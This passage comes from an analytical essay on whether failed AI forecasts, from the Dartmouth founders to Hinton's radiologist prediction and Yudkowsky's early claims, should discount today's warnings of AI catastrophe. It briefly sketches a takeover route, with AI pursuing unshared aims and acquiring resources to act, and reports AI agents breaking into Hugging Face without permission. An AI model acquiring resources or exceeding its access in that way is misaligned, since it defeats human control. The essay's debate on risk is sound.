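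The failed dates still weaken the credibility of the warnings somewhat. When Good wrote that the intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, he was judging how hard it is for a machine to build a cleverer one. He had misjudged by decades how hard it is for people to build a clever machine at all. A reader who knows this can reasonably be less sure that machines would improve each other quickly, while still agreeing that a machine much cleverer than its makers would be difficult to control.

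### How typical the optimists were

People remember these forecasts because they were bold, which makes them a poor sample of what researchers thought. Muehlhauser reports that the vast majority of early AI publications contain no estimate of how soon the field would build human-level machines. He suggests that sceptics may have had less motive than optimists to write down their expectations.

The mathematician Richard Bellman, who worked at RAND, like Newell, attacked Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions within months. In *On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, Bellman (1958) sarcastically advised aspiring prophets to follow a "Principle of Optimism" and never make negative predictions. In *Reply*, Simon and Newell (1958) summed up his complaint as a charge that they had been "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist".

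Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, argued in 1961 that tasks such as translation might need a type of computer that did not yet exist and might be very difficult to invent. Two years later he wrote that the problem of machines clever enough to take over was "a long way in the future", if it ever came. At a 1961 panel, McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, that progress would be fast. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a long attack on the field's methods, which Muehlhauser considers largely correct, for roughly the right reasons.

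Muehlhauser also tried to imagine how he would have judged the matter in the 1960s. He thinks he might well have shared the founders' optimism if he had studied the subject for fewer than 15 hours and talked mostly to people like Simon and Minsky, but would probably have come to agree with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40 hours. He concedes that hindsight makes this hard to know. If he is right, a careful outsider could have discounted the optimists by studying their arguments, before their forecasts failed.

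In 1972, the British AI researcher Donald Michie conducted the earliest survey, questioning 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field. He asked how long it would take to build computers with the intelligence of an adult human. According to Muehlhauser, 27 percent said 20 years or less, 32 percent said between 20 and 50 years, and 42 percent said more than 50. On the usual view that no computer had reached that level by 2022, the first two groups were wrong and the third, which was the largest, was right.

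Minsky's forecast of a "generation" would have put him towards the optimistic end of Michie's sample. But the survey does not show what researchers believed when Simon and Minsky made their forecasts, because by 1972 the field had already suffered several disappointments. In 1966, for example, an official committee reported that no machine had translated general scientific text, and the American government cancelled its funding for machine translation. Michie does not seem to have asked his respondents how confident they were, so the survey also cannot show whether they were well calibrated.

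After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The next boom, in the early 1980s, was mainly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. Researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of that boom, to warn colleagues against overselling. One collection of published forecasts contains only three made by individuals between 1971 and 1992. Critics who say AI researchers have always promised human-level machines within a couple of decades are therefore wrong about that period. Many researchers seem to have learned from the founders' mistake, which makes it harder to treat poor judgement as a permanent trait of the profession.

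### Ninety-five dated predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) counted predictions instead of choosing famous ones. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) had searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 predicted when a machine would have roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He used the midpoint if the prediction was a range and the median if a source pooled many experts' opinions, so a whole survey counted the same as one person's remark.

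Some experts' predicted dates differed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular theories about how forecasters choose these dates. The first is that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. The data didn't support this, as only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The second is that forecasters always predict AI in about 20 years, which is soon enough to make their work seem important but too distant to embarrass them during their careers. The data gave this some support, since 34 of the 95 predictions placed AI between 16 and 25 years ahead.

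Their most damaging claim was that expertise made no difference. They counted 21 of 62 expert predictions (34 percent) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39 percent) in the 16-to-25-year range. They found the same pattern in the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed, and took this as a sign that newer forecasts might have the same errors. That last comparison is weak because the failed predictions were bound to have fairly short horizons. A forecast made in 1965 for 2030, for example, could not have failed by 2012.

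The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column recording who was an expert. One column recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, and one possible entry was "expert authority", which seems to have meant that the person relied on an expert's intuition, their own or someone else's, without giving further reasons. That label was on 62 predictions, the same as the number of supposed experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

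The two groups they had compared were therefore jumbled. Five people, including Good and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter had counted as a non-expert, while Darrach, the *Life* journalist, had counted as an expert. Armstrong sorted the predictions again, this time by the forecaster's occupation, and separated researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities, from other AI researchers:

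| Group | Share predicting AI in 10 to 25 years | Share predicting it in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong warned that the data were "incredibly sparse". They suggest that ordinary AI researchers are less likely than AGI researchers or futurists to expect AI in 10 to 25 years. The claim that experts' predictions are indistinguishable from non-experts' has lost its support, but nobody has used these data to show that any group is more accurate.

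The forecasts still disagree widely, so many of them must be wrong by decades. Outside the "others" group, they also still tend to favour dates 10 to 25 years ahead, though the cause is unclear. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) describes the evidence for a habit of saying "20 years" as weak and finds little sign that any such habit is a bias. AI Impacts puts more weight on selection. People who are hopeful about AI are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who expect it soon are more likely to publish a date. AI Impacts guesses that selection for optimism makes a group's forecasts about two decades earlier.

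Armstrong and Sotala also had a reason to distrust these predictions that did not depend on their data. Experts judge best when they quickly learn whether they were right, and someone who forecasts human-level AI may wait decades to find out. A later paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014), adds five case studies, including the Dartmouth proposal and Dreyfus's criticism of AI, and concludes that experts are generally overconfident. Both papers recommend being much less certain about any date, which counts equally against a scientist who is sure that human-level AI will arrive within five years and a critic who is sure that it will not.

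### From the founders to today's warnings

Most of the founders promised benefits. Simon told his audience of operations researchers that computers would soon help with the vague, unquantifiable problems that executives face every day. Such promises also brought in money. Patrick Winston, a senior AI researcher, recalled in the 1980s that he and his colleagues had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration" when funding was hard to get. That motive doesn't obviously apply to scientists who warn that their own field may kill everyone.

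Turing was another early exception. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes him predicting in 1951 that "at some stage" people "should have to expect the machines to take control". But the forecasts that failed were about capabilities, and they are best compared with today's capability forecasts, such as the one Hinton passed on to reporters in September 2026, that superintelligence is only a few years away. The failed forecasts cannot test a risk warning, because the machines that worried Good and Turing did not arrive on time and nobody found out whether people could control them.

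The founders are also different people from the scientists who warn today. Simon, Newell, Minsky, McCarthy and Good had all died before the 2023 statement on extinction. Hinton and Bengio also come from a different school of AI research. Simon and Newell built programs that followed explicit rules of thumb, whereas Hinton spent his career on neural networks. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book proving that simple neural networks had severe limits, and funding for research on them "soon dwindled to almost nothing", according to Russell and Norvig's textbook, which Muehlhauser quotes. A critic who counts Minsky's forecasts against Hinton is therefore blaming Hinton for the judgement of someone who helped to push neural networks aside.

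The critic can answer that researchers of any school may share the weakness. The Conversable Economist post suggests that the most imaginative experts in a field may be so excited by its advances that they understate the difficulties ahead. This could happen to someone who builds neural networks as easily as to someone who writes chess programs, and Hinton's forecast about radiologists suggests that it happened to him. Such excitement would explain why scientists expect powerful machines too soon, but not why they overestimate the danger. A critic who cites the founders' failed predictions against the warnings themselves therefore needs a separate argument that scientists exaggerate the danger.

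## The case for discounting the warnings

People who want to discount the warnings can argue that the founders' missed dates are relevant even though they don't show that scientists exaggerate the danger of AI. A voter or senator who hears Hinton speak cannot check his reasoning about neural networks, just as she cannot check a surgeon's reasoning about her heart. She has to judge him by things she can check, such as whether he has been right before.

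### What a layperson can check

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree with each, what third parties such as universities think of their competence, whether either has an interest or a bias, and their track records. He thinks track records may be the best evidence of the five.

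Goldman argues that a novice can judge an expert's record in a field she knows nothing about, because a claim she can't check at one time may become checkable later. In 2001, only someone with special knowledge could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone outdoors there on the day will know. If an expert's claims of this sort repeatedly turn out to be true, the novice can infer that he knows something she doesn't, even if she never learns how he does it. Luck is a poor explanation when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks the right medicine from tens of thousands.

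Hinton's forecast about radiologists suits Goldman's test well, because few people in 2016 could say what deep learning would do to the profession, but by 2021 anyone could see that hospitals still employed radiologists. Under the test, experts earn trust through repeated success, so a critic can ask which successes entitle Hinton to be believed about AI's effects on the world, without claiming that this one miss proves him ignorant.

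Defenders can object that one viral clip is not a track record. Goldman himself admits that novices can only occasionally find out an expert's record, and gives the example of a juror who cannot leave the courtroom to look up the witnesses. Hinton's early commitment to neural networks also passes the test, since anyone who uses a chatbot can now see that they work. Critics can answer that the radiology forecast is closer to the subject of the warnings, because it concerned what would happen once people had AI, while his success with neural networks concerned how to build it.

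Defenders can also point to the number of experts who agree, since hundreds signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Goldman uses simple probability theory to show that a count of experts can mislead. He relies on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. In a made-up example, a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI poses a grave danger, or odds of 1 to 9. She believes that Hinton is twice as likely to raise the alarm if the danger is real as if it isn't, so his warning has a likelihood ratio of 2 and moves her odds to 2 to 9, or about 18 percent. A warning from a second scientist who is just as reliable and reached the same view independently would double her odds again, to 4 to 9, or about 31 percent.

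But suppose the second scientist follows Hinton, and would have echoed his warning 80 percent of the time whether or not the danger was real. His agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the reader should stay at 18 percent. The same would be true of a thousand followers like him, so a critic who thinks the signatories took their opinions from Hinton and Bengio can treat the long list of names as one or two opinions. Goldman would probably not go that far, because he thinks scientists criticise one another so readily that a novice may often presume they are partly independent. A scientist who studied Hinton's reasons, looked for flaws and found none would add some evidence, even though she first heard the argument from him.

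Evidence about interests is more of a problem for the critics. Goldman cites a study of cancer drug research in which 38 percent of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Hinton left Google in 2023 and warns against the technology that made his name, whereas many of the people who play down the danger sell AI. Critics can reply with another of Goldman's points, that a whole research community may exaggerate its findings to attract money. This applies to some extent to researchers whose funding depends on concern about AI, but less to Hinton, who was already famous.

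### From a capability to a catastrophe

The second argument for discounting the warnings is that they may repeat Hinton's mistake. He predicted what would happen in hospitals from what a machine would be able to do, and overlooked much of what lay between the two. Arguments for catastrophe also predict effects on the world from a capability, so they may overlook just as much.

| | Radiologists | Catastrophe |
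|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI reads scans better than doctors | AI outperforms people at most intellectual work |
| What has to follow | Hospitals let AI read scans alone, and radiologists have too little other work | AI pursues aims that people don't share, and gets the money, computers or machinery to act on them |
| What may get in the way | Payment rules, legal liability, other duties, more scans | Limits on access, plans that fail, people who notice and intervene |
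| Predicted effect | The profession disappears | People lose control or die out |

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have developed this line of thought at length, arguing that AI is a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet, which changes the world only as fast as people and organisations can adopt it. They also distinguish what an AI system can do from its power to affect its surroundings, and say that people can limit that power. In separate work they argue that estimates of the chance of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no comparable extinctions to count and no accepted theory for calculating the odds. Like Huang's complaint about the 10 percent figure, this argument is a reason to distrust low estimates as well as high ones.

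In the essay *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026), Ben Landau-Taylor argues that predictions of technological doom have a related gap, because they move from the claim that a disaster is possible in principle to the claim that it will happen soon, with little attention to the practical difficulties. One of his examples is a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on when AI would transform the world. Cotra wrote that she had assumed a "relatively unrealistic path" because it was simpler to analyse. The simplification is less of a fault because she stated it openly, but people who repeat the resulting date tend to leave it out.

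Radiologists kept their jobs partly because hospitals, insurers and regulators all had a say in whether AI replaced them. This may weaken the comparison with the warnings, which are largely about AI that acts without anyone's permission. Hinton cited to reporters an incident in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face without the company having adopted them. Slow adoption protects people from such systems only if their developers keep them contained.

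Another objection is that catastrophe depends on a long series of steps and won't happen if any one of them fails. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) discuss this objection in *AI Risk Skepticism* and reply that AI already does harm and will become more dangerous as it grows more sophisticated. Their reply is about harm in general and doesn't show that any route leads to extinction. A better reply is that there may be several routes. If a route has five steps, each with a 70 percent chance of happening given the steps before it, the chance that it leads to disaster is about 17 percent. With three such routes, all independent, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is about 42 percent. These numbers are invented, and real routes would overlap, but the example shows that requiring many steps does not by itself make the danger small.

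The critic can accept both objections and keep Cantrill's point about long chains of causes. An AI that acts without permission needs computers and electricity, and it may need money, laboratories or human help. A layperson has reason to rely less on Hinton's word for these later steps than for the first step, which he has studied.

### Dates that move

Arjun Byju was a college student when Hinton made his forecast, and he trained as a radiologist anyway. In a 2024 essay for The New Republic, he complains that such predictions can always be updated, and finds it "telling" that Hinton has since moved on to AI's existential risk, the risk that it will destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. Byju does not explain why, but a critic could argue that Hinton has replaced his embarrassing forecast that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 with a claim that can't embarrass him in the same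 way, because a warning that AI may one day escape control has no date on which it fails.

In Palladium, Landau-Taylor extends the complaint to other people, noting that careful thinkers speak of scenarios and models worth considering, so nobody can prove them wrong when the disaster doesn't happen. *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, later added a note saying that 2027 had been its forecasters' single most likely year, while their median estimates ran from 2028 to 2032. (A median is the year by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened.) Yudkowsky, who has warned of extinction from AI for longer than almost anyone, deliberately gives no dates.

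Undated warnings have a weakness as evidence of good judgement. If a scientist says that AI might cause a catastrophe at some point, a year without one is almost as probable if he is right as if he is wrong. He loses little credibility and gains none when nothing happens, so he can't build a track record that would let a layperson take his word for it.

These examples don't all support the suspicion of bad faith. *AI 2027* gave its longer estimates in a footnote when it was first published, so the later note clarified the forecast without changing it. People should also revise a forecast when they learn something new. According to Hinton, researchers' dates for superintelligence have moved closer, whereas someone who wanted to postpone embarrassment would move them further away. Hinton's own turn to existential risk came soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so new evidence explains it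 at least as well as embarrassment does.

Critics can grant all this and still expect a forecaster who misses one date to be less confident about the next, and to say in advance what would change his mind. Hinton's claim that AI will replace every call-centre worker suggests that he has not become much more cautious about jobs. The complaint is weaker against someone who gave a modest probability to a broad range of years, and a warning that people repeat for decades may be early rather than wrong.

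Byju himself says he is in no position to disprove Hinton's warning, and he is as impatient with people who mock AI's failures as with people who say AI will replace everyone.

### Coffee, bombs and overpopulation

The last of the four arguments is about everyone who has raised an alarm about something new, not just AI scientists. LeCun has compared the fear of an AI catastrophe to old fears about coffee. In his comparison, rulers once thought coffee houses would wreck the social order, but people now drink coffee without worry, and the fear of AI will one day look just as foolish.

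The coffee story is weak evidence on its own. In Palladium, Landau-Taylor makes a much stronger case with a history of the technological apocalypses that large numbers of people have expected since the First World War. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through air power. The Second World War killed about 7 percent of Europe's population, which Landau-Taylor says is roughly the share that died in the Thirty Years' War of the 17th century. After 1945 people expected nuclear explosions to end civilisation, then radioactive fallout, then a "nuclear winter" in which smoke from burning cities would block the sun. In 1968 the zoologist Paul Ehrlich predicted mass starvation in the 1970s. In 1972 *The Limits to Growth* warned of the exhaustion of raw materials and poisoning by industrial waste. From the late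 1980s many people believed that global warming would make the planet uninhabitable.

Landau-Taylor thinks these scares spread in much the same way. Intellectuals describe a danger that would be fatal in its most extreme form. Some of them then use looser assumptions to give a vivid account of how it could happen within a decade or two, and activists, journalists and novelists repeat the account without the caveats. The public waits 20 or 30 years and loses interest, usually without anyone refuting the original argument. He attributes the pattern to a strong demand for such stories since the world wars. If he is right, many people would believe in an AI apocalypse whether or not one was coming, so the spread of the belief is weak evidence that one is.

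An opponent can answer the coffee story with cases where people worried too little, such as tobacco, which killed millions of smokers, and lead in petrol, which poisoned children. It is easy to find examples of both needless alarms and warnings that people should have heeded. To judge the next alarm by past ones, somebody would have to count both kinds in a fair sample, and nobody seems to have done so. Coffee is also a poor example of a needless alarm. Rulers feared that people would plot revolution in coffee houses, and coffee-house politics did contribute to revolutions in England and France.

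The same objection applies to parts of Palladium's history. Landau-Taylor writes that smog and toxic waste stopped being a serious threat after most wealthy countries made industry clean up in the 1970s, and that manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. Warnings may have helped bring about those measures, in which case they were useful even though the worst did not happen. He also credits the interwar pessimists with foreseeing the bombing of cities. Nuclear weapons still exist, and researchers still disagree about nuclear winter, so it is too early to call every nuclear warning a false alarm.

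Critics can reply that Landau-Taylor tries to cover all the major popular predictions that technology would end civilisation, rather than picking a few convenient cases. By a rough count, there were eight predicted threats before AI, and none has ended civilisation: interwar weapons, nuclear explosions, fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming.

Even so, eight false alarms are too few to justify confidence that the ninth is false too. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for estimating a chance from a short record, adds one to the number of times something has happened and divides by the number of times it could have happened plus two. For no disasters in eight cases, it gives 1 in 10. This is not a serious estimate of the danger from AI, since the rule treats all the cases as alike and ignores everything else known about them. The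 record also can't include a warning of extinction that came true, because nobody would be left to write it down.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy go further and say that using the past to dismiss the risk from AI "stands on shaky ground", given how fast and unpredictably AI develops. But if the past were no guide, people who expect superintelligence soon could not rely on past progress either. Landau-Taylor's conclusion is more moderate. He accepts that technology's power to destroy grows over time and that each prediction deserves to be examined on its merits. He advises against believing a prediction, however distinguished its supporters, without an argument that covers every step.

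### Garfinkel on Yudkowsky

The most careful use of failed predictions against someone warning about AI comes from Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher who shares the concern. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute and, with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, did more than anyone to develop and popularise the idea that advanced AI could destroy humanity. By 2022 Yudkowsky was writing that misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with what people want, was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel worried that newcomers were taking this certainty on trust, so in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) he reviewed Yudkowsky's earlier predictions to see whether they justified that trust.

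Two of them clearly failed. Until at least 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology, the ability to build things atom by atom, to arrive suddenly and to cause human extinction by default. He guessed it would arrive "no later than 2010". As Garfinkel understands it, this fear was much of the reason for founding the institute, which at first meant to build a superintelligent AI quickly enough to control nanotechnology. In 2001 Yudkowsky apparently believed that his small team would build an AI that surpassed human abilities between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The institute also announced a new programming language, Flare, which it expected to solve problems that no other language realistically could.

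Garfinkel concedes that it may be unfair to bring up what someone believed at 20. He still counts the nanotechnology prediction because Yudkowsky had already thought about the subject a great deal, and because the prediction closely resembles his present view of AI. In both cases, Yudkowsky was far more confident than most people that a new technology would soon kill everyone.

Garfinkel calls his next examples disputable. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky expected a small team with little computing power to find a few deep insights and write an AI that could reprogram itself. The AI would then improve so fast that it transformed the world almost at once. Hanson asked about economic output growing by a factor of a hundred billion billion in a week. Yudkowsky said this didn't sound right except perhaps at a late stage, after the AI had nanotechnology. Garfinkel considers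 even a much weaker version of this forecast extreme and finds the reasons for it thin. One was that a human genome takes up less than a gigabyte, and another was that a modest change in brain design seems to separate people from chimpanzees. AI has since advanced through enormous amounts of computing power and data, which fits Hanson's side of the debate. But Hanson did not foresee deep learning either, and he praised a project that now looks like a dead end.

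Garfinkel also argues that Yudkowsky overrated his own arguments. Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50 percent in the early 2010s. In Garfinkel's view, the case for doom still had important gaps then. It relied heavily on the assumption that AI's abilities would leap very suddenly, which many researchers have since come to doubt. Garfinkel tells readers who find the early arguments convincing to disregard this criticism.

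He admits that his examples are "cherry-picked" and that a fuller survey would surely make Yudkowsky look better. He also acknowledges that he had not properly read some of the documents he discusses, and saw about a 50 percent chance that he would later want to correct something. He thinks choosing examples selectively is normally bad practice, but defends it here because Yudkowsky already commands great respect and often draws attention to his own successes. That defence works if the aim is to bring down an inflated reputation, but not if the aim is to measure how often Yudkowsky is right.

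Garfinkel concludes only that Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk deserves no more deference than that of any other intelligent person who has studied the subject at length. He recommends reading Yudkowsky's arguments and notes that many other experts are very concerned. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage, and calls even that "extremely high" in a sense.

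Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected in the comments under Garfinkel's post. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but considered him one of the world's best few thinkers on a very difficult topic. He argued that most people with cleaner records have them because they never made big claims, and that people who break new ground, unlike weather forecasters, should be expected to have mixed records. Ngo thinks deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky did well by that standard because many people who once ignored his concerns came to share them.

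Garfinkel replied that he was willing to grant that Yudkowsky was an unusually innovative thinker, but that this didn't mean his probabilities deserved unusual weight. The people Garfinkel was addressing already took the risk seriously and needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was 5 percent or 99 percent. Originality doesn't help much with that, because a person can be the first to notice a danger and still judge its size poorly.

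Ngo responded by correcting Yudkowsky's estimates for overconfidence while still giving his outlook substantial weight. In his example, a project's value depends on whether Yudkowsky's main claims are right. Yudkowsky is 90 percent sure of them, and other researchers give them a 10 percent chance. Halving Yudkowsky's figure to 45 percent and giving it 30 percent of the weight produces a combined estimate of about 20 percent. The project then looks twice as valuable as it would to someone who ignored Yudkowsky, which Ngo considered a small difference in such an uncertain field.

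Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, thought the difference could be vastly larger, so that whether a famous warner's number is right would matter a great deal to someone dividing a budget. He compared spending on AI with spending to prevent pandemics that could cause extinction. If AI is 99.99 percent certain to kill everyone, as Shah had heard that Yudkowsky believed, preventing such a pandemic saves humanity's future in only one case out of 10,000. If the chance is below 50 percent, it does so in more than half of cases.

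A few weeks later, Ngo (2022) set out his own view more fully in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*, which proposes that people weigh one another's advice instead of averaging one another's probabilities. In his example, a student is considering applying to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One adviser says she will probably get in and regret going, while another says she would love it but has almost no chance. Averaging their estimates gives her a fair chance of a fairly good outcome, though both advisers would tell her not to put much effort into applying. Ngo adds that overconfident people may still rank the options correctly, so someone who is too certain of a warning may still give good advice. But he admits that good evidence about the quality of someone's advice is scarce, and that in practice people may have to judge advisers mostly by the accuracy of their predictions.

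Ngo's defence fits Hinton well, because he too was an original thinker whose central idea most of his field had rejected. A senator who followed Ngo's approach would seriously consider Hinton's reasons for fearing a loss of control but discount his certainty. If she followed Garfinkel's, she would also read the reasons, but she would give Hinton's estimate of the danger no more weight than those of other researchers who have studied it for as long. She would still have to weigh Bengio's alarm against LeCun's dismissal, and Hinton's mistake about radiologists would not help her choose between them.

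## The case for judging the warnings without the record

A senator could examine experts' claims instead of comparing their records. People who think the record has no bearing on the warnings want to judge arguments about AI as mathematicians judge proofs, without looking up the author's earlier mistakes.

### When the speaker matters

An ad hominem argument attacks the person who makes a claim in order to discredit the claim. Logic textbooks have traditionally listed it as a fallacy, because a fool or a liar can still say something true. The case for worrying about AI can be put in premises that don't mention Hinton:

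1. People will probably build AI that is far more capable than they are.
2. They may fail to give it aims that fit their own.
3. If they fail, they may be unable to stop it.

If these premises are true, there is a danger, regardless of who points it out. Hinton's Nobel Prize can't make a false premise true, and none of the premises concerns his failed prediction about radiologists.

The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton, who wrote *Appeal to Expert Opinion* (1997) and *Ad Hominem Arguments* (1998), thought that personal attacks are sometimes reasonable. A lawyer commits no fallacy by showing that a witness has lied before, because the jury has only the witness's word for what he saw. The attack becomes a fallacy when a critic uses it to dismiss reasons that don't depend on the speaker's word, or treats it as proof that the claim is false.

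Walton considered appeals to experts reasonable too, but only provisionally. A listener should be ready to withdraw her trust if she gets bad answers to six questions, which are easy to apply to Hinton:

| Walton's question, in brief | Hinton's warning |
|---|---|
| How credible is the expert? | He has won the highest honours in computing and a Nobel Prize |
| Is the claim within his field? | Partly: he knows neural networks, but not power grids, weapons or governments |
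| What exactly did he claim? | A serious chance of catastrophe, not a certainty |
| Is he personally reliable? | He left Google and has no obvious financial motive, but he has been overconfident |
| Do other experts agree? | They are divided |
| What evidence does he have? | Arguments and incidents that other people can examine |

The radiology forecast is relevant to the second and fourth questions because Hinton was overconfident about a field he didn't know well. It isn't relevant to the last two.

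Huang's attack on Hinton mixes good and bad objections. "All of his predictions have been wrong," he told the podcaster Ezra Klein in September (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). This is an ad hominem argument, and an exaggerated one, because Hinton was right about neural networks. Huang also called predictions of doom hurtful (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*), but a warning can hurt people and still be true. He made a better objection when he said, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific" (Geo News, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning*), because this is a request for evidence, which is Walton's sixth question.

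Hinton responded on CNN by suggesting that Nvidia has a commercial interest in rapid AI development. His reply is also ad hominem. It gives people a reason not to take Huang's word that the danger is negligible, but it doesn't answer his request for evidence.

Hinton has made his own record harder to set aside by deliberately offering his reputation as a reason to believe him, and he can hardly object when people examine it. According to the Greek news site iefimerida, he says in the documentary *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About* that his reputation has made him a spokesman, so he has a duty to speak out and must stake all of that reputation on this cause. In *Geoffrey Hinton*, an interview on the Nobel Prize's website, he hoped the prize would make him "more credible" when he says that AI models understand what they are saying.

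His defenders can answer that he uses his fame to get a hearing, after which people should judge his arguments for themselves. People can do that with the three premises, but not with his estimate that AI has a 10 to 20 percent chance of wiping out humanity in the coming decades. The figure is his personal judgement, not a calculation from data, so anyone who adopts it is taking his word for it. In October 2026 he told The Guardian that nobody would board a bus after hearing that it had a 10 percent chance of crashing. He is right, but a sensible passenger would also ask who made the estimate and how accurate that person's past estimates had been.

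### Dated and undated claims

In the same interview, Hinton said he was pointing to a serious risk and not predicting anything specific. This distinction is the second reason for setting the record aside. Unlike the forecast about radiologists, a warning that AI has a serious chance of causing a catastrophe this century would not be disproved by a decade without one.

Those ten years would prove little, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a scientist said in 2026 that there was a 10 percent chance of catastrophe by 2100, spread evenly over the 74 years. That implies only about a 1.4 percent chance in the first ten years. A reader who initially considered this forecast and a forecast of no danger equally likely to be right would, if no catastrophe had happened by 2036, still give the scientist's forecast a 49.7 percent chance of being right. The scientist should then lower his estimate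 for the rest of the century to about 8.8 percent, because part of the dangerous period would be over.

But if he had placed eight of those ten percentage points in the first decade, a quiet decade should cut his estimate for the rest of the century to about 2 percent. A warning without a deadline can therefore lose credibility, depending on how soon the person giving it expects the danger.

Hinton's warnings have become more specific. In the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*, he said that "Nobody really knows what's going to happen" and that he was just sounding the alarm. By October 2026 he was telling The Guardian that people had only a couple of years to adapt to the "alien beings" they were creating. iefimerida reports that he also thinks humanity will find out within ten years, perhaps sooner, whether it can manage AI's risks. An uneventful decade would count against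 the last two statements much more than against the first.

He also expects an AI disaster comparable to Chernobyl by the end of 2027, such as a cyberattack that causes widespread power cuts or a week-long collapse of the financial system. In iefimerida's account he says that this could happen, but in Știrile ProTV's Romanian account, *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*, he says that it will. Kennedy's (2026) November headline, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, also left out the doubt. An uneventful 2027 would prove Hinton wrong if he said "will", but would only make his judgement look somewhat worse if he said "could".

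Huang has said there is virtually no chance of AI causing human extinction by 2030. He and Hinton could both be right, because Hinton's estimate covers decades. If humanity survives past 2030, Huang's prediction will have been correct, and Hinton's estimate for the remaining years will hardly have changed.

An error about when superintelligence will arrive, like I. J. Good's, doesn't remove the need to control it. A delay from 2030 to 2050 would reduce the danger only if people used the 20 years to work out how to control such machines, or if the danger came from progress too fast for anyone to notice and correct a fault. A critic who cites past errors about speed as a reason not to prepare also makes it less likely that anyone will use the extra time.

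This defence applies only to mistakes about speed. If the scientists giving the warnings have overlooked a practical obstacle, as Hinton did in his forecast about radiologists, the catastrophe may never come. To find out whether they have, people must examine the arguments, as defenders of the warnings recommend.

### How many researchers agree

The warnings would also exist without Hinton. On 13 October 2026, the day The Guardian published his interview, he and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in signing an open letter, as Constantin reports. The letter called for an international body to set standards for containing AI models that can hack, and to record when containment fails. A survey is better evidence of what a profession thinks, because an open letter includes only people who agree with it.

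Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. It surveyed 1,580 of them for the latest edition, in 2024, and its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up their view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". For the previous edition, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), it surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023, about 15 percent of those contacted.

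One of their questions asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent from 1,321 respondents. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers. Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent is two to four times the median, although his covers only the coming decades.

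These answers make it hard to dismiss the danger as one old man's pessimism. More than two-thirds of the researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48 percent of these optimists still saw at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Depending on the question, between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of all respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes that bad.

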